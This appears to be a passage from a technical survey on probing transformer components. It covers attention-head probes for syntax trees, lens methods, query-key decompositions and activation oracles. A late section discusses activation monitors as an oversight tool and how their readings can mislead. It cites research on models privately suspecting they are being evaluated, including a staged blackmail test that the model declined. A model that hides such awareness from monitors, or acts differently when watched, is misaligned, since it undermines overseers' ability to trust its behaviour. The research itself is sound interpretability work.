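Pimentel and colleagues tested their principle on attention heads, the only components of a transformer that receive several tokens at once. The probe had to recover a sentence's dependency tree, in which every word has one parent and the main word attaches to an artificial root.

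1. Run the frozen network and record the vector hᵢ of every word at one layer. Add a vector of zeros, h₀, to stand for the root.
2. Create a query matrix Q and a key matrix K with random values. The score for word j as the parent of word i is s(i, j) = (Q hᵢ)ᵀ(K hⱼ).
3. Apply a softmax over the candidates j, which turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ.
4. For each possible tree, multiply the weights of all its links. Divide the correct tree's product by the sum of the products for all trees.
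5. Adjust Q and K to raise the resulting probability of the correct tree.

A real head also divides each score by the square root of the head's size. The probe can skip this step without losing any expressive power, because rescaling Q has the same effect. The head's size does limit what the probe can express, however. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that the rank of the matrix KᵀQ cannot exceed this size. If Q and K each have 64 rows and the vectors have 768 numbers, the probe can compare words along at most 64 directions.

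In "cats chase mice", the correct parent of both "cats" and "mice" is "chase", and "chase" attaches to the root. Suppose the probe gives each word's correct parent a weight of 0.8 and the two alternatives 0.1 each.

| Word | Root | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.1 | – | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| chase | **0.8** | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| mice | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** | – |

The correct tree has the product 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. There are nine trees in which exactly one word attaches to the root. Their products sum to 0.64 for the three trees with "chase" at the top, 0.01 for the three with "cats", and 0.01 for the three with "mice", for a total of 0.66. The correct tree's probability is 0.512 / 0.66 = 0.776, or −log₂ 0.776 = 0.37 bits of surprise. A uniform guess among the nine trees would give 3.17 bits.

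Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. A sentence of 15 words has 15¹⁴ of them, about 29 quadrillion. The matrix-tree theorem gives their sum as a single determinant. In the version for trees with one root, which Koo and colleagues published in 2007, the matrix has a column for each word. The diagonal entry is the total weight that the word gives to other words as parents, and the other entries are the individual weights with a minus sign. The weights for the root then replace the first row. For "cats chase mice", the rows are:

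- 0.1, 0.8, 0.1
- −0.8, 0.2, −0.8
- −0.1, −0.1, 0.9

Expanding the determinant along the first row gives 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.66, with one term for each possible top word. A computer does the same calculation for a 15-word sentence almost instantly, and the optimiser can use the determinant's gradient.

### How much of the tree one head could extract

Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish. In English, they also probed RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later models of the same type. They also probed an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. The probes had a head size of 64, the same as the three trained models.

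V-information also requires a probe that receives no activations. Pimentel and colleagues trained this probe on a learned vector for each position in the sentence. The results measure how much better the main probe does with activations than this probe does with position alone, which allows guesses such as attaching each word to the one before it. This is the simple kind of subtraction, since the main probe did not also receive the position vectors.

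They estimated the mutual information with a stronger parser that passes each word through an MLP before a bilinear comparison. They trained 50 versions and kept the best estimate for each language. The table gives the best layer of each model in English.

| Model | Best layer | V-information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | V-coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 90% |
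| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 31.2 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 89% |

A single comparison the size of one attention head could recover most of what the stronger parser recovered. The probe did much worse on the untrained model. Random weights usually preserve a sentence's information, so training must have changed how easily a head can extract the tree.

The other languages followed the same pattern. The stronger parser found about 31 bits per sentence in Basque and Tamil but only about 15 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the lower Turkish figure to shorter sentences, but length can't explain the whole difference, because Turkish also had fewer bits per word. Turkish sentences averaged 10 words and Basque ones 13, which works out to about 1.5 bits per word in Turkish and 2.4 in Basque.

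The percentages are less certain than they look. A better parser would raise the estimate of 31.2 bits and lower all three coefficients. The attentional probe and the parser also have separate position-only baselines. If the attentional probe uses positions less well than the parser does, its baseline uncertainty is higher and the activations can reduce it by more. That could inflate its coefficient, as in the example with restricted probabilities.

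### Forcing the query and key to be equal

Pimentel and colleagues also trained a version with K = Q, which resembles earlier "structural" probes that compare words through a single matrix. In English it extracted at most 23 bits, compared with 28.0 for the full probe. They conclude that earlier work restricted the probe too much and so underestimated what a head could extract.

At a width of 768 and a head size of 64, the full probe has 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights and the restricted one has 49,152. The two probes therefore differ in capacity as well as form.

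Setting K = Q limits how well the probe can predict directed trees, because the score for "chase" as the parent of "cats" then equals the score for "cats" as the parent of "chase". If the root's vector stays at zero, every word's score for the root is also zero. The three trees that link "cats" to "chase" and "chase" to "mice", each with a different word at the top, therefore have the same total score. Each word has exactly one parent in every tree, so the same softmax denominators appear in all three products. The three trees are then equally probable, so the restricted probe can't give the correct one a probability above one third.

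In a sentence of 15 words, uncertainty about which is the top word can be as high as log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits. Pimentel and colleagues describe the root's vector as initialised to zeros and list only Q and K as the probe's parameters. If the vector stayed at zero, this uncertainty could account for much of the five-bit gap. The full probe avoids the problem because its query for "chase" can give every other word a negative score, leaving the root as the best candidate.

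### What BERT's own heads do

The probe's success doesn't mean that any head in BERT computes such trees. Pimentel and colleagues checked this by putting the attention weights from BERT's trained heads into the tree formula and measuring the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words that receive the correct parent. No head came close to the trained probe in any of the four languages.

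Two details of this test made it harder for the heads. BERT has no root token, so Pimentel and colleagues set every weight for the root to zero. This affects one word per sentence, about 7% of the words in an average English sentence, so it can't explain a large gap. They also describe BERT as having eight heads and rank eight per layer. The base version has twelve heads, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) state in *What Does BERT Look At?*, and dividing its hidden size of 768 by its head size of 64 also gives twelve.

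Clark and colleagues had already examined all 144 heads of the English version and reached a similar result. They took the word each head attended to most as that head's prediction. The best single head scored 34.5, while always choosing the next word scored 26.3. But some heads did very well on one type of relation.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun ("**the** cat") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
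| Direct object to its verb ("chase **mice**") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("**was** chased") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Subject to its verb ("**cats** chase") | 58.5% | 45.5% |

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found that some attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa specialize in particular dependency relations, but that no head parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

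Clark and colleagues then combined the heads in a classifier with two learned weights per head, one for each direction of attention, which reached a UAS of 61. When the weights given to the heads also depended on the two words' meanings, represented by fixed word vectors, the score rose to 77. This second classifier scored 30 with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, and a small network with only word vectors and distances scored 58. BERT's heads together therefore contain much more information about the syntax tree than any single head.

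Scoring a head against the labels may also underestimate what it does. In a phrase like "the dog's bone", one BERT head links "'s" to "bone", whereas the standard annotation links "dog" to "bone". A head that consistently uses a different convention gets a low score, while a probe trained on the annotation learns the annotators' convention.

### The limit applies to what a head could do

The probe's result is an upper limit on what a real head extracts, and Pimentel and colleagues do not establish how much less real heads extract.

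*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates the difference with two systems that receive the same signal and have the same family of possible predictors. Both systems have one bit of V-information, because the best predictor in the family makes no errors. But one system runs a predictor that is always right, while the other runs one that is wrong half the time. V-information depends on the family and the data, so it is the same for a head that compares grammatical number and for a neighbouring head whose query matrix is all zeros.

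The probe also contains parts that no head has, most clearly the step that normalises over trees. In the "cats chase mice" example, the softmax weights alone give the correct parents a joint probability of 0.512, or 0.97 bits of surprise. Dividing that probability by the sum over valid trees reduces the surprise to 0.37 bits, because it rules out combinations such as "cats" and "chase" being each other's parent. A head has no mechanism for this, so the tokens it attends to need not form a tree.

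The position-only probe has the same step and also benefits from it, so the step doesn't necessarily add 0.6 bits to the V-information. But the measurement is still of a head with a parser on top. Pimentel and colleagues' phrase for their probe, "exactly resembles", fits the query-key product and the softmax but not the tree step or the added root vector.

A real head also passes on less information than the probe reveals. Later layers don't receive its attention weights, only the weighted sum of value vectors that the head adds to the residual stream. A head could therefore attend to every correct parent and still add no useful information about grammar to the residual stream.

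### One head or several

The principle is to copy a component, but it doesn't specify how to divide the network into components. An attention head is a natural unit because the architecture defines it. However, Clark's results suggest that parsing is spread across multiple heads, and recent studies of other models support this.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. In the attention layers, pieces with a recognisable function typically spanned several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial data for which the required calculation is known. That calculation determined only the heads' total contribution, so individual heads didn't have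 to correspond to separate parts of it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists the extent to which heads share computations as an open question about attention.

Heads in BERT can share the work of reading information, which affects both halves of the comparison. Each head reads at most 64 directions, but the twelve heads in a layer can together read all 768, so the layer might extract bits that a single head misses. The frozen-head test scores each head separately, so it would miss a tree that twelve heads represent in parts.

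A researcher could copy the whole attention layer instead. The probe would then need a rule for combining twelve sets of attention weights into one prediction. The network has no such rule to copy, because it combines the heads' outputs rather than their weights.

### Three reasons for a probe's error

A poor result is informative about a component only if the component's form caused it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore split the average loss on test data into four terms:

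test loss = H(Z | R) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

- H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal reader.
- ε₁ = H_V(Z | R) − H(Z | R) is the expressivity error. It is the cost of restricting the reader to V.
- ε₂ = H_θ(Z | R) − H_V(Z | R) is the training error, where θ stands for the weights that the probe actually learned. It is the cost of not finding the best function in V.
- ε₃ is the measurement error, the difference between the loss on the test set and the true expected loss. It shrinks towards zero as the test set grows.

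Zhu and Rudzicz had earlier split the loss into an information term and a single divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. The new version splits that divergence into ε₁ and ε₂.

In the number-agreement example, the best linear probe has a loss of one bit, all of it ε₁. A bilinear probe that stopped training early and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, all of it ε₂. The researcher sees only the total loss, so if a bilinear probe also had a loss of one bit, the researcher could not tell from that alone whether the activations lack the information or the training failed.

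The architectural bottleneck principle is about ε₁, so it relies on ε₂ being small. Pimentel and colleagues expect this for a probe as small as theirs, which seems reasonable but is not guaranteed. If the probe learned one full 768 × 768 matrix, training would be a convex problem and could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. Splitting the matrix into Q and K keeps the probe to the head's size but makes the problem non-convex. Copying the head more closely therefore loses the convexity that Alain and Bengio valued in linear probes.

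Any training error also lowers the estimate, so the 28.0 bits for BERT are probably a slightly low estimate of an upper limit. If the probe finds the tree, an attention head could find it too. A failed probe is weaker evidence that a head could not, because a better-trained probe might have succeeded.

### Why copying a large component says little

The balance between these errors changes as the component grows. Pimentel and colleagues consider a probe that resembles the whole of BERT. Such a probe could express almost any relevant function, so ε₁ would be close to zero. But it would have many weights to train on a limited set of labelled sentences, so ε₂ could be large, and the result would then mainly reflect how well the training went.

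Xu and colleagues provide a bound that makes the dependence on size explicit. With N examples and log-probabilities between −B and B, the error in estimating V-information is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

The complexity term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions in V can fit random noise on N examples. It usually falls in proportion to 1/√N, but it is higher for more flexible sets, so a larger component needs more data. The bound also assumes that the optimiser finds the best function for the training data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses V-information with language models as the readers, notes that nothing guarantees this for function sets this large.

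Better training wouldn't fix the method, because even a perfectly trained copy of a very large component would give nearly the same result at every layer that preserves the text. As the probe family V grows, V-information approaches mutual information, which is the same for all of these layers.

Copying the component that reads the activations is most informative when that component is too limited to read some of the information in them and small enough to train as a probe. An attention head meets both conditions. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2, with 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, has about 4.7 million weights in its two matrices. This is 48 times as many as the attentional probe has, so memorisation and training error are more serious concerns.

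### Copying a head from a current model

BERT's heads are simpler to copy than those of most current language models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists two differences that arise even in older decoder-only models. GPT-2 and GPT-J both normalise the residual stream before attention, so a probe on the raw stream would need the same step. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, where a probe can read them, but GPT-J encodes position by rotating the queries and keys inside each head. A copy of a GPT-J head must include that rotation to use distance as the real head does. If a model also normalises its queries and keys, the copy must too.

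A bigger obstacle is the mask that stops tokens in a decoder-only model from attending to later ones. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) represents this as a score of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. In "cats chase mice", "cats" comes before its parent, "chase", so a probe with this mask would give that link a weight of zero. The correct tree would then have zero probability and infinite surprise, however well the model encoded the sentence's structure.

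A masked head could still find the link from the other end, since "chase" can attend to "cats", but then the softmax would no longer fit the task. Softmax weights sum to one, which suits a search for parents because each word has only one. But a word can have links to several earlier words. In "cats often chase mice", both "cats" and "often" depend on "chase", so they would have to split its attention weight. A faithful copy would need a different task, or a different final step in place of the tree formula.

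In many recent models, several query matrices also share one key matrix, which is called grouped-query attention. This doesn't change what a single head can compute, but a probe that copies a group of heads would need to share its keys in the same way. For layers without softmax attention, which include most layers of Qwen3.5, the researcher has to build a different probe.

No study appears to have repeated the attentional probe on a current decoder-only model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probably comes closest. It probed 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including decoders. One of its probes predicts each word's parent with a softmax over the other words and the root. But that probe has no separate query and key. It learns a single matrix with 256 rows and scores each pair by the distance between their projections. It also has no causal mask,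 so unlike a decoder's attention heads, it can look from a word to a parent later in the sentence.

Two other recent papers on syntax in language models also use distances, and neither uses a probe that reproduces a query-key product. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the structural probe and an extension that adds the direction and type of each link. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a single projection with 64 rows, which happens to be the head size in BERT, on the same English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used.

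The gap is part of a wider focus on BERT in research on the grammatical abilities of transformers. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and that researchers have used probing much less in recent years. The direct evidence that a single head could extract most of a sentence's tree still comes from three models released in 2018 and 2019, none of which has a causal mask.

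## The view that a probe should use the network's own trained weights

Even when a probe is built like an attention head, the researcher trains its query and key matrices, so the network may contain no head with those weights. In BERT, the attentional probe recovered most of a sentence's grammatical tree, while none of the model's own heads recovered nearly as much. A researcher can examine what the network's own trained weights extract to learn what the network does read, rather than what a component of that shape could read.

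Weights that were never fitted to the labels can't memorise them. But a probe that uses only these fixed weights misses anything outside the directions they read. Most methods therefore also learn something beyond the network's original weights, ranging from a small correction to a fine-tuned copy of the whole network.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, learns nothing. It takes an activation h from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers and applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding:

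scores = U norm(h)

For "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the scores of "are" and "is" at every layer and see where the plural verb starts to score higher.

That comparison depends on a single direction, the difference between the unembedding's vectors for the two words. Suppose a middle layer's activation is (x, 0), where x encodes grammatical number, and the difference between the vectors for "are" and "is" is (0, 1). The dot product is zero for both singular and plural, so the lens shows no preference for either word. If a later layer copies x into the second coordinate, the lens shows a preference at that layer, even though the middle layer already contained the information.

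The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a learned matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

scores = U norm(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's predictions match the network's own final predictions on ordinary text. In the example, A would learn to move x from the first coordinate to the second. The method needs no human labels, but in a large model A has millions of weights and can learn computations that later layers normally perform. If an activation identifies France and the model will eventually answer "Paris", A can learn to turn the France direction into the Paris direction before the network has retrieved the capital. An accurate prediction from the tuned lens therefore does not show that the layer already holds the answer.

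Researchers at Anthropic take the correction from the network's derivatives instead. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each coordinate of one vector changes each coordinate of another. Their Jacobian lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their version groups the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. The new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

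All these lenses describe an activation only through scores for words in the vocabulary. They also apply the unembedding to activations from earlier layers, although in the network itself it reads only the last layer, and the attention heads and MLP layers in between read the earlier ones. Applying the principle strictly to a middle layer means using the weights of the next component, such as the query and key matrices of an attention head.

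### Finding the features that a head compares

A head's attention weights show which tokens it attends to but not why, because the dot product reduces everything two tokens have in common to a single score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) recovers the features behind that score from the head's own queries and keys, without any training.

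1. Choose a feature and record the head's query vector q for many tokens.
2. For each query, find a key k⁺ from a token that matches it on the feature and a key k⁻ from one that does not. Keep everything else about the two tokens as similar as possible.
3. Multiply each query by each key to get a matrix, and average the matrices separately for matches and mismatches: C⁺ = E[q k⁺ᵀ] and C⁻ = E[q k⁻ᵀ].
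4. Subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
5. Apply a singular value decomposition, ΔC = L Σ Rᵀ. The main columns of L give the feature's directions among the queries, and those of R give its directions among the keys. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size estimates how many dimensions the feature takes up.

In the number-agreement example, let the verb's query be (y, c) and the noun's key be (x, d), where c and d depend on the sentence's topic and not on number. The product xy is always +1 if the words agree and −1 if they disagree. The average of cd is the same in both cases and the mixed products average to zero, so ΔC has a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The topic therefore cancels out, and the single nonzero entry shows that number occupies one dimension.

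A match can appear in the decomposition without affecting attention. If the query were (y, 0) and the key (0, x), ΔC would still contain a single 2, now off the diagonal, but their dot product would always be zero. The average effect of a match on the score, before scaling by the head's size, is the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔC, which is 2 in the original example and 0 in this one. A researcher also has to check that the query and key directions line up, or change the keys and see whether attention changes.

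Lee and colleagues did both, starting with a task whose features they had designed. A single attention head received 16 vectors of 32 numbers each. Each vector contained two hidden features and one of ten class labels. Another vector, the selector, contained the same two features as one of the 16, but encoded them through different matrices. The head had to attend to the matching vector and output its label. In most settings it reached 99% accuracy.

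The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each of the two features when together they needed fewer dimensions than the head's 8 or 16. When they needed more, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. In a head with 16 dimensions, a feature made of three plus-or-minus signs appeared as the eight corners of a cube, and the queries and keys fell on the same corners.

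To test causation, the researchers swapped part of the key vector at the correct position with the same part of the key vector at a random other position, leaving the rest of each key unchanged. Swapping the part in the directions of both features moved all the attention from the correct position to the other. Swapping the part in the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

They then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in Llama act as filters. Given a list of items and then a category such as "fruits", they attend to the fruits. For each of five categories, the difference matrix had only one dimension, out of the 128 in a Llama head. Exchanging keys within these five directions moved only part of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, so these heads also compare something else.

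A second test used prompts that listed nine objects and their boxes, such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about one of the objects. A head could find the right box by matching the object's name or its place in the list. Lee and colleagues found separate directions for each in the heads that located the box. Place in the list took up two or three dimensions, and the name took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

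This evidence reflects the network more directly than an attentional probe's accuracy does, because every direction comes from vectors that the head computes. But the researcher still has to name the feature in advance. In the toy task, the method returned each feature as its designers had defined it, even though the head had split it into separate coordinates.

### Expanding the score into pairs of features

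Anthropic's QK attributions remove the need to choose a feature for each test. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. If fₐ are the features active at token i and g_b those at token j, the head's score is, apart from constant scaling,

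score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b fₐᵀ (QᵀK) g_b + terms for the bias and the error

The error is whatever the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can sort them by size. If each side has 20 active features, a bias and an error, there are 22 × 22 = 484 terms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An analysis of what the heads move shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The expanded scores show that the heads attended to that word because it was a name, and in particular the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads (3 to 10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than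 half as many heads needed this edit, probably because other heads otherwise compensate when one stops attending to "Sally".

With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently, one between "Mary" and the token after "Mary", and the other between names of aunts and uncles. A probe with only one query direction and one key direction could not represent both.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* looked for the same pairs in GPT-2 small by a different method. It trained dictionaries of 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features to reproduce the attention weights rather than the activations, because much of the variation in scores disappears in the softmax. Of roughly 69 million possible entries, one for each pair of features in each head, more than 99.9% turned out to be unnecessary. That figure overstates the result, because 80 to 95% of the features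 never activated. Among pairs of features that did activate, 80 to 90% could be dropped.

Expanding an attention score does not fully explain attention. The softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to "Sally" because every other token scored low. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find such cases. Rotary position embedding also adds information that is not in the residual stream. Finally, the features come from a trained dictionary, so this approach still involves learning, but in the dictionary instead of the probe.

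### When the trained weights lag behind the activations

The strongest evidence against relying on the network's own weights comes from models early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training. They read each copy's final activation, just before the unembedding, in two ways. They used a linear probe to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, and they checked whether the model's own unembedding scored the correct verb form above the incorrect one.

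The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at 50. Training lasted 143,000 steps.

| Model and example | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Unembedding, step 512 | Unembedding, step 2,000 | Unembedding, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
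| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

At step 512, a linear probe could extract the subject's number almost perfectly, but a researcher who trusted only the unembedding would conclude that the models had no information about it. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance, so the linear probe was not just recognising words. In the first four rows, the best unembedding from any other intermediate training step was also at chance.

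The probe and the unembedding disagree because they read different directions, as in the example of the logit lens. Training brings those directions together, and a short calculation shows how. After each prediction, gradient descent changes the unembedding's vector for token v by

Δu_v = η (1[v is correct] − p_v) h

where η is the learning rate and p_v is the probability that the model gave to v. Suppose that the activation is c + s after a plural subject and c − s after a singular one, and that the model gives "are" and "is" equal probability. One plural example adds η(c + s) to the difference between the two words' vectors, and one singular example subtracts η(c − s). The shared part c cancels and leaves 2ηs. The difference therefore turns towards s, the direction that separates singular from plural. The unembedding reaches it through many small updates, while the probe's optimiser looks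 for it directly.

If this account is right, an unembedding that learns faster should close the gap sooner. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate, and compared how well a probe and the model itself could predict how common the next word would be. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final losses were almost the same. The experiment used one run per setting on models with 31 million parameters, so it is stronger evidence that the learning rate can matter than of how much it matters in large models.

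Another experiment applied a later unembedding to early activations. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own unembedding chose the right verb form in 80.0% of the simple sentences. With the unembedding from the end of training, the same activations gave 92.5%. When the researchers rotated the final unembedding as a whole to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the angles and distances between the words' vectors and changes only their orientation relative to the activations. The improvement therefore came from the direction in which the final unembedding places "are" relative to "is", which the activations at step 1,000 already suited, rather than from a better-organised vocabulary. The researchers conclude that the final unembedding is not a neutral decoder for early activations.

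Their measurements on ordinary text call for similar caution, because only 2.3% of the test tokens were English, the language of most of Pythia's training data. Across all test tokens, replacing the unembedding at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats, which suggests a long lag. On the English tokens, the same replacement raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best replacement lowered it by only 0.05 nats.

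By the end of training, the gap between the probe and the unembedding had closed for simple sentences but not for some others. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was 100% accurate on sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", while the unembedding was 75% accurate. A linear probe can therefore decode some information from a trained model that the model's last layer does not express. The gaps were even larger on tasks that compare two numbers, but there the probe was already 86 to 89% accurate on the untrained network, probably because it recognised individual numbers.

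A defender of trained weights can accept all of this. At step 512 the model could not choose between "are" and "is", and the unembedding correctly reflects that. The result is a problem only for someone who treats a failed reading as evidence that the information is absent, or who uses a model's outputs to determine when it learned something.

### A copy of the whole network as the reader

A researcher can also read an activation with all of a network's weights at once. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) inserts the activation in place of one token in a prompt that asks the model to describe it, then lets the model continue the text. The trained weights stay unchanged, but they may be given an input they never received in training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that an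 unmodified copy of a model wrote nonsense when given activations from a later layer as if they were word embeddings.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model that has been further trained, through small added matrices, to answer questions about activations in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They were trained on about a million examples, with activations taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and they also worked on fine-tuned versions of the same models without further training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method that feeds the activations from each layer into the same layer of the copy, so that each layer's weights receive the kind of input they were trained on.

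Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and often nobody knows what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by training two copies together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both learn to reduce

E ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

They first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which let the reconstructor explain 30 to 40% of the variation in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this share to between 60 and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the descriptions were not carrying the information in a hidden code.

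Interest in such tools has grown because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

### Whether the copy reports or infers

A copy of a language model can do far more than a linear probe, so the old worry about expressive probes applies to it even more strongly. If an activation encodes the question "What is 17 times 23?", the copy may work out 391 itself, even if the original model had not.

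The descriptions contain guesses. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about details, and that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. The training objective helps explain the guesses because it can reward plausible but false statements. Deleting a false but related statement harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, presumably because even the wrong book title indicates that the subject is Korean history.

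Oracles have related faults. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed, to cancel out the oracle's own bias towards the option named last. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle not mentioning a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that are present in an activation but that a fine-tuned oracle fails to put into words.

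Claims about what a model believes are harder to check than claims about a text. In a staged test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never wrote that it suspected a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model may have had that suspicion, or the verbaliser may have inferred it from familiar details in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, but a verbaliser making its own inferences would produce the same pattern. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, which suggests that it sometimes mistakes a conversation's topic for the model's belief.

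Interventions provide better evidence. Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time the model abandoned "rabbit", usually for "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't specify a number. The descriptions therefore correspond at least partly to directions that affect behaviour.

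The best evidence for reporting, rather than inferring from the text, comes from a case where the text offers little to infer from. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They saw the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They later found that the likely cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

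Even here, the verbaliser may be inferring the answer rather than reading it from the model's activations. It began as a copy of the model it describes, so it may have the same tendency to predict Russian from faint cues in an English prompt. Repeating the test with a verbaliser built from a model that was not trained on those examples would help to separate the two explanations.

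## Whether better results come from the match or from added capacity

A probe built like an attention head may do well because it resembles the head, or because it can fit more patterns than the probe it is compared with. The results from BERT don't show which explanation is right, because the full attentional probe had twice as many weights as the version with equal queries and keys. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of bilinear and MLP probes doesn't settle this either, because it used ELMo, which has no attention heads to match.

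One test is to keep the number of weights fixed and change only the function that uses them. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to an existing probe for finding syntax trees.

### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a syntax tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "cats chase mice", "chase" is one step from each of the other words, and "cats" and "mice" are two steps apart. The structural probe, from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, learns a single matrix B that moves the words' vectors to positions with similar distances:

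D(i, j) = ‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖

Training adjusts B to shrink the average gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in each sentence. The researcher then builds a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. The usual score is the percentage of correct links. The links have no direction, so a link between "cats" and "chase" doesn't show which word is the parent.

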